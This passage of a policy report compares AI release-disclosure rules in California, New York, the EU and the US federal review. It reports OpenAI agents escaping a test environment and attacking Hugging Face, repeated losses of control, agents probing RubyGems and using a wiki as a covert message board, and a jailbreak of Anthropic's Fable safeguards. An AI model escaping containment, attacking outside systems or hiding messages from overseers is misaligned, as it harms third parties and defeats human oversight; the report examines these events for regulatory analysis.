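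A decision to shelve a model therefore triggers no report under SB 53. The law was already in force when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and they brought the act much closer to SB 53. Earlier descriptions of the act can therefore be wrong about its current requirements.

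California and New York require the same frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk the same way, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A developer should be able to write one document for both states. Their rules differ on incidents and the regulator.

New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If Model X's developer discovered an incident on 1 May, it would have until about 4 May to tell New York and until 16 May to tell California. After three days the company may know little more than that something went wrong, so New York could receive a less complete account of the incident than California.

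The reports go to a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. The office had no name yet when the law firm Davis Polk described it. It must set up two reporting channels. Developers and the public can use one to report critical safety incidents, and the other is presumably for summaries of risk from internal use, as in California. The office can enforce some of the provisions against large developers, and the state's attorney general can enforce others.

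New York's department can also write detailed rules. California's SB 53 lets Cal OES write rules only about which federal standards can replace the state's incident reports, and the Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions. New York could therefore require more than California without passing another law, for instance by specifying what an incident report must contain.

New York's office may also publish more. According to a press release from the governor, cited in a law firm's Mondaq article that predates the amendments, the office would assess developers' compliance and report its findings publicly each year. California's annual summary covers incidents and does not rate developers. If New York's reports name companies, readers could learn from a government source which developers had met their obligations.

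For Model X, the New York filings would otherwise match California's. The company would publish a transparency report on 1 April, or on 1 June if the partners were evaluators, and the 1 September decision would not require one. This assumes the example takes place in 2027 or later, because developers had no obligations under the RAISE Act for models they released in 2026.

Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, with similar provisions on frameworks, transparency and incidents.

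### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

No federal measure had displaced either law by early December 2026, despite several attempts. In November 2025, members of Congress proposed overriding state AI laws through the annual defence bill. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) records that 36 state attorneys general opposed this, and the proposal did not become law. On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order favouring a light national policy on AI. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the Department of Justice also has a task force targeting state AI laws, including California's. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the task force has to win in court to block one.

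The most direct threat is a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act. For three years after enactment, it would override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that nobody has formally introduced.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Cal OES may designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute for the state's incident reporting if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose to follow the federal standard would comply with California law even if that standard did not require it to send the state anything. Companies would avoid filing a second report, but the state could lose the information it uses to compile its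 annual summary.

### The first year of compliance

Outsiders have to judge compliance largely from developers' websites, because SB 53 does not require the state to list the companies the law covers or the reports they have published. OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards with their major releases in 2026, but a published card does not show that a company has disclosed everything the law requires.

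The clearest allegation of a violation concerns OpenAI. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits it to assess each new model for four risks and assign the model a tier from one to three for each. The risks are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no tiers in the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The group counts at least three violations, which could bring penalties of up to $3 million if each card counted as one violation.

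OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This is a reasonable answer for cyber offence, where OpenAI published a rating of "Critical" for Astra. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says is not a category in the older framework. OpenAI could argue that the alignment tests it published for Astra serve the same purpose. But SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarise the results of assessments made under it, and readers can't find Astra's tier for loss of control.

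The Attorney General would have to bring that case and does not appear to have done so. Rob Bonta has instead pursued OpenAI over an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of the company's experimental agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on 29 September. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California laws.

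State officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This conclusion is plausible under the statute. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, or damage close to $1 billion. The deception category comes closest to covering the attack, because the agents got out without OpenAI noticing. But escaping a test environment is not necessarily deception, and the agents were being evaluated on their cyber abilities. The committee's analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of the incident categories to events that actually cause harm, so an earlier draft might have covered the attack.

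California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The caption cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. One possible reason is that those laws allow a court to order a company to change its practices, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

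OpenAI disputes the case. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Mills, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*). Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the material OpenAI handed over included blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

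Bonta's office obtained the figure of 80 by questioning OpenAI, which it already suspected, during an investigation. If the other losses of control resembled the Hugging Face attack, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report most of them, and a developer that attracts no suspicion can keep similar events secret.

Cal OES explains how to file reports but gives no count of those it has received. The first public indication should be the annual summary due from 1 January 2027. The summary may be very short, and because it covers only critical safety incidents, it could omit the best-known AI incident of 2026. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that few problems met the threshold, or that companies did not report them.

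### Disclosure without prescribed standards

SB 53 followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 and Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 was narrower from the start, and legislators weakened it further. According to the committee, the provisions they removed in response to opponents included independent audits from 2030, a maximum penalty of $10 million and the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee called the result "very light-touch" and noted that it prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures.

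Critics object that developers write the rules the state judges them by. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This gives developers a reason to promise little. OpenAI faces an allegation because its framework contains a specific commitment to assign tiers. A company that had promised only to "consider relevant risks" would be almost impossible to catch breaking its promise. Customers, investors and journalists also read the frameworks and may notice an empty one, which puts some pressure on developers to promise more, but the law does not add to that pressure.

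Defenders reply that nobody yet knows what the standards should be. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and for basing rules on demonstrated rather than hypothetical risks. A fixed test written into law in 2025 might well have been obsolete by the time Astra broke out of a hardened browser. Companies would still have had to pass it, and might have put less effort into developing better tests.

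*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute, gives a more developed version of this argument. Policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early, or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose the evidence, which the state can use to write better rules later. Some authors have an interest in the outcome, because one joined Cal OES and another joined Anthropic after doing the work.

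The argument depends on the state receiving the evidence, and the Hugging Face attack showed that it may not. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California has to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) both covered the request. Reason's preference for demonstrated risks is also a weaker argument for leaving the law alone now that escapes from test environments are a demonstrated risk.

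California's government has moved towards the critics' position. On 18 November it recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California has two new laws on AI auditors, but Moses points out that neither requires a developer to hire one, and that no state law sets a safety standard a model must meet before release.

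The critics have the better case on incidents, because the reporting threshold is too high to produce the evidence that the defenders themselves want. The defenders' caution has more force on standards, because a bad standard could itself do harm, whereas an unnecessary incident report mostly takes some staff time. A safety standard would limit which models companies may release, but it would not reveal that a company had shelved one. To learn that, the state would need a new reporting trigger, such as the start of internal use or the cancellation of a planned release.

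## Notifications and reports required by the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to tell the European Commission, the EU's executive, about a very large model within two weeks of knowing that its training will pass a set threshold. This deadline comes before the developer starts using the model internally, and can even come before training starts. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. Most of what the office receives is confidential, so it can know about a model months before the public does.

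The act puts its heaviest duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models. It states those duties briefly, and a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 adds most of the detail.

| Document | Trigger | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Training compute passes 10^25 operations, or the developer learns that it will | Two weeks | The Commission |
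| Safety framework (code) | Notification | Four weeks to adopt it, then five working days to send it | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Model Report (code) | Placing the model on the EU market | By that day, with a short extension in some cases | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Incident report | A serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
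| List of systemic-risk models | None | None | The public |

### Notification and classification

The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure* reproduces the notification rules and the recitals, which explain the law's purpose. According to the recitals, developers can know that a model will pass the threshold before they finish training it, because they reserve computing power well in advance. Early notice lets the AI Office start talking to the developer before release, which matters most for models released with open weights.

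The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold. Article 52 doesn't require a release date, the intended users or the reasons for building the model. A notification therefore covers only the first of the five questions about a release decision, which model it is, and the developer may later change the model's name.

A developer can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, posing no systemic risk despite its size because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The article does not require the Commission to publish the argument or its response, so outsiders may never learn that a developer contested a classification.

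The Commission can also classify a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can do this when a developer has failed to notify it, or when a smaller model meets other criteria. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

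These powers help only if the Commission knows the model exists. It can learn of a released model from the news, but for an unreleased one it depends on the developer, a leak or an employee using the office's new whistleblower tool.

### The list the Commission must publish

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and kept up to date, while protecting intellectual property and trade secrets. It sets no deadline and doesn't specify what the list must contain beyond the models. A list of names alone would be useful, because independent groups now have to estimate which models exceed the threshold.

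The European Commission does not appear to have published such a list by early December 2026, though it should have the material for one. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the Commission, confirms that the AI Office has been receiving information from developers since August 2025, but it does not name any developers or models. Until the Commission publishes the list, outsiders cannot verify a claim that a particular model is on it.

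Confidentiality could justify leaving out a model that its developer has not announced, but it is a poor reason for leaving out models that anyone in Europe can buy. Yet at a press briefing on 11 September, the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, which cites the German news site heise. The Commission does publish other lists. Its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* mentions a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, though those organisations volunteered.

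### The code of practice and the Model Report

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta declined to sign when the code came out. A developer that does not sign must still meet the act's requirements on testing, risk, security and incidents, but has to find its own way to show that it does.

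Each signatory writes a safety framework covering the main systemic risks. The Commission's list of these risks, quoted by Fortune (2026), matches the four for which OpenAI promises to assign tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework. The match supports OpenAI's explanation that it wrote that document to fit particular legal requirements.

The company must also state in its framework who is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this part of the code, which divides the work into four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the process works. The company's management bodies must make sure that the people responsible get enough staff, money, information and computing power. An AI Office official can learn from the framework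 which roles take part in a decision, but not whether anybody objected to a particular release.

The Model Report covers one model, and it comes closer than any other document so far to a full record of a release decision. The developer describes the versions that it sells or uses, the differences in their safeguards, and how it has used the model itself, including for developing other models. It must then give its reasons for proceeding:

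- why it considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable, including the margin of safety it has allowed;
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- how it made the decision, including whether outsiders' input informed it.

The Model Report contains the company's justification for releasing the model, along with the test results and safeguards, so an official can check whether the justification follows from them. A California transparency report can summarise the risk assessments without explaining how the results led the company to release the model.

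The developer still chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the code's general requirements, and supplies most of the data in its Model Report, even when the report includes an outside evaluator's findings. The report's main advantage over a system card is that its recipient can question the developer and, since August 2026, penalise it for a false answer.

The public gets much less information. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive material. To learn why a company released a model, people in Europe will usually have to read its system card, as people elsewhere do.

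Some older models have no Model Report yet. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 comply with the act, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains.

### Internal use and models withheld from Europe

A Model Report is due when the developer places the model on the EU market. This means making it available there for the first time, for distribution or use, in the course of a commercial activity, even if the service is free. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain what "placing on the market" means (EU Reporter, 2025), and they cover apps, programming interfaces and downloads.

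The Commission's guidelines treat a developer's internal use of its model as placing the model on the market, unless Recital 97 of the act exempts that use. The recital exempts use for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

A model that only helps researchers run experiments is exempt, but one that screens European job applicants is not, because it affects their rights. An unreleased model that a company uses to check customers' requests for signs of misuse is probably not exempt either, at least when the company couldn't offer its product safely without those checks. A model that writes much of a product's code is harder to classify. Programmers could in principle write the code themselves, but a company that has reorganised its work around the model may no longer be able to do without it.

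The EU rule covers more than California's SB 53, under which purely internal use never counts as deployment. But the developer first judges what is essential, and the AI Office may not know enough about the company's work to question that judgment.

A developer can also release a model everywhere except the EU. The act covers companies from any country, but only if they place a model on the EU market, so the developer would not have to submit a Model Report for that model. It is less clear whether it would still have to notify the Commission. Article 52 ties notification to training compute rather than release, but according to the recital, the purpose of notification is to help the AI Office anticipate models coming onto the market. A developer that had ruled out the EU from the beginning could argue that the AI Office had no release to anticipate.

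If the original developer clearly excluded the EU but another company puts the withheld model into a European product, the guidelines treat that second company as the model's provider. A small software firm could then have duties that it lacks the records and staff to fulfil.

Public bodies also sometimes have to wait for access to a model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (10 September 2026) reported a three-month wait. A public body can therefore receive a developer's documents about a model without being able to test it.

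### Model X in Europe

Suppose the company behind Model X has signed the code and intends to sell the model in Europe. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations, 30 times the EU threshold. If the run lasted 90 days at a steady pace, it began on 12 October of the previous year and passed 10^25 operations three days later. The latest possible deadline for notification would then be 29 October. The real deadline would be earlier, because the company must have known the size of the run when planning it.

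| Date | What the AI Office receives | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| By 29 October, previous year | Notification | Nothing |
| 20 January | Nothing, if the internal use is exempt | Nothing |
| 1 April | Model Report, if partners can use Model X in the EU | Possibly a summary |
| 1 June | Model Report, if none was due in April | The launch announcement and possibly a summary |
| 1 September | Nothing | Nothing |

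The Commission would hear of Model X at least seven months before its general release, and about five months before California's emergency agency might.

The company's choice of partners determines whether it must file a report in April. If one of the 40 partners is a German bank, the pilot places Model X on the EU market. If all are American and their contracts forbid use in Europe, the report is not due until June. If the company also excludes Europe from the June release, no report is due. The AI Office would then have been notified of a model sold only outside Europe, and Europeans would learn that it was unavailable to them when they tried to sign up.

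The company shelves the stronger variant in September, and how much the office learns about it depends on how the company made it. If the company trained the variant further from Model X, the two might count as the same model, and no new notification would be due. The guidelines give only indicative criteria for when a modification creates a new model, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. If the company trained the variant from scratch, it would have notified the Commission of a second model but never sent a Model Report for it.

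A notification with no Model Report is the closest thing to a record of a shelved model under any of the laws described so far. The AI Office could not tell from it whether the company had shelved the model, delayed it, kept it for its staff or withheld it from Europe, but the office could ask. Outsiders would need to see the notification to know that a report was missing.

### Serious incidents

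The act requires developers of systemic-risk models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, describes the template that the Commission provides for these reports.

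The code sets deadlines for an initial report. They run from when the developer becomes aware of the model's involvement:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

Several parts of the code also cover near misses, which the act doesn't mention. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that a near miss can oblige a signatory to reassess its framework or update a Model Report. The AI Office could therefore learn of an event that falls short of a serious incident, but probably later and in less detail.

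### How the AI Office learned of the Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 publicly tested these rules. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In a blog post quoted by DW, OpenAI called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said its models had entered Hugging Face's systems to achieve a test's goal.

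A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had privately informed the Commission of their separate incidents before these became public. That statement comes from an unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, so the timing is uncertain. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* separately confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. Members of the European Parliament apparently received no private notice and, like the public, had to rely on OpenAI's blog post.

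Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. Küsters, of the think tank Centre for European Policy, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the duty to report incidents applies to developers of models already on the market. On this reading, the AI Office has no clear reporting channel for the most demanding tests, because developers run them before release. Herbosch (2026) considers this incident reportable in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, but warns that future ones may not be.

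Two models were involved, though Küsters describes only an unreleased one. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a business association, points out. The exemption for testing before release can hardly cover a model that has already been released. OpenAI would have had a much better argument for staying silent if the unreleased model had acted alone.

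The exemption cannot cover everything that happens before release, because developers have to notify the Commission of a model while they are still building it. It also excludes testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe planned trials, so it fits an unplanned escape poorly. Küsters suggests that the Commission settle the matter through the code, guidance or a dedicated reporting mechanism. This would be better than leaving each developer to interpret the exemption during a crisis.

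Two later cases show that outsiders can learn little about incident reports. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

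The other case concerned a German-language wiki that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Hennis writes that the Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about it, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. Both apparently rely on the same Commission warning that incident reporting was "not just a tick-box". Euractiv is probably right, because it is a news organisation that specialises in EU affairs and it stood by its account eleven days later, whereas Hennis writes for a training firm. A public register of incident reports, even one with only dates and company names, would have shown whether OpenAI had filed one.

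### The AI Office's powers and first requests

Developers' duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could engage with them only informally. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model for testing, and require a developer to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, 3% is $15 million, fifteen times California's maximum for a single violation.

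The office still prefers to begin by discussing a developer's practices with it, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues. These are quicker than formal proceedings, and companies may speak more freely in them. But outsiders can't tell what the office asked for, what it received or whether the developer changed anything as a result.

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, supports that date. It reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Forkast gives 29 August, which must be wrong, since Euractiv had reported the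 requests three days earlier. A third date, 1 September, is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

The requests covered copyright and safety, which some accounts conflate. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Virkkunen confirmed that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, but did not name them. She said the Commission had not asked every developer because it was already in close contact with some. A company that received no request may therefore have been unusually cooperative.

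On safety, Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor AI can steal a model;
- how much access they give outside evaluators;
- what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations;
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The answers could reveal much about companies' reasons for past releases. None of the topics she listed covers which models a company has delayed, shelved or kept for its own staff, although the office could ask about that too.

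The public learned the topics and the approximate number of companies asked about copyright, but did not see the letters, the answers or any findings. Two recipients became known in October, when Euronews reported that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Virkkunen said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. These match the August topics, so the October reports may describe the same letters rather than a second round.

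In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a report that the questions covered the number of incidents, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It still had to ask how many incidents there had been, which suggests that the reports it had received did not give a complete count.

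Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories object that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. The AI Office can already demand access to a model and repeat a test. Verifying training compute is harder because it requires records of which chips ran and for how long, which only the developer and its cloud suppliers are likely to have.

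## The US federal review of models and the restrictions of June 2026

The US federal government reviews some AI models before their release under a seven-page framework that it keeps secret, whereas California and the European Union publish the rules under which developers report to them. In June 2026, before officials had finished the framework, the government caused Anthropic to shut off two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Outsiders know about these events mostly from the companies, letters that journalists obtained and a lawsuit.

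### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and anyone can read it in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a review with four steps:

1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
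2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are above the threshold, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials.
3. The developer of a covered model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

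Developers take part voluntarily. The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have it to themselves, so the public may have to wait much longer than 30 days.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone build a biological weapon or had deceived its testers. A developer also has to ask the government whether its model is covered, because it can't work this out for itself as it could under a law that set a threshold in training compute.

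The order does not require anyone to publish the threshold, the list of covered models, the outcome of a review or the names of the partners. Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". An outsider who relied on this process alone could not answer any of the five questions about a release decision.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, so officials kept their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

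The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role, arguing that because the agency's director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors, while officials keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, but they work under contracts with the Pentagon, which the NSA is part of. They would therefore be more independent of the developers than of the NSA.

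### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had ninety minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

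This makes it hard to say who decided to withdraw the model. Commerce barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic then shut it off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model gone for Americans too, and knew that the company could comply only by shutting it off. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, allows that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic. One official's remark to the news site Axios, that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, supports Transformer's reading.

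The public learned of the order from a statement by Anthropic, which had received the letter. Commerce did not publish the letter, so for the first few days Anthropic's statement was the only description of it. On 15 June, Rozenshtein, a law professor, still had to infer which powers the department was using. Bloomberg published the letter the next day.

### Whether access to a model is an export

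The letter was an "is informed" notice, a confidential message telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the two provisions that Commerce cited. One concerns exports for military intelligence purposes in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

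Neither fits the order well. Commerce applied the restriction to nearly all foreigners except lawful US residents, so a teacher in Toronto, for example, lost access partly under a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia. The department also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

A more basic difficulty is that export controls apply only to exports. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee a copy of a model's weights, that would probably count. But an ordinary user only sends prompts and gets answers, without receiving the weights.

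The Commerce Department's precedents suggest that this is not a release. In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Anthropic might have added that the rules exempt software that is already widely available.

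One of the two arguments on the government's side relies on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, so that access gradually transfers some of the capability. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the rules on deemed exports exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, distillation is a weak reason to treat a chat with a model as one.

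The other argument, which Rozenshtein considers, is that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for developing a cyberweapon, are controlled technology. This could justify controls on dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. The letter also named the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

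On balance, Commerce had a reasonable case for keeping the weights from Anthropic's foreign employees and a weak one for cutting off customers. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled. Outsiders could debate that question only because Bloomberg had obtained the letter. Anthropic had accurately described the order's effect but had not mentioned that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence.

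### The competing explanations

The government disclosed no specific threat, so the public heard its reasons from individual current and former officials. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way round Fable's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said this jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. An unnamed White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort", used only after the government had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

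Another official told Axios, in remarks quoted by Transformer, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is compatible with the first explanation, but the two imply different conditions for lifting the restrictions. Anthropic could repair a safeguard, but it had no control over the security of federal computer systems.

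Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow jailbreak, which exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It also said that the government had known about them before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

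Outsiders could have tested this claim by giving GPT-5.5 the same tasks, but they would have needed Amazon's demonstration. Without it, they had to choose between two descriptions of evidence that neither side had shown them. The open letter is useful support for Anthropic, but its signatories could judge only how ordinary the described capability was, not whether the description was complete.

A third explanation is that the administration wanted to punish Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two were still in litigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly did not plan to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

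That last report is the best evidence of unequal treatment, but it became weaker within two weeks, when the government also restricted a model from OpenAI. Hostility toward Anthropic may still have influenced how the government acted, since OpenAI got a request and Anthropic got an order with a ninety-minute deadline. The government says, however, that Anthropic had already turned down a request.

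### How the suspension ended

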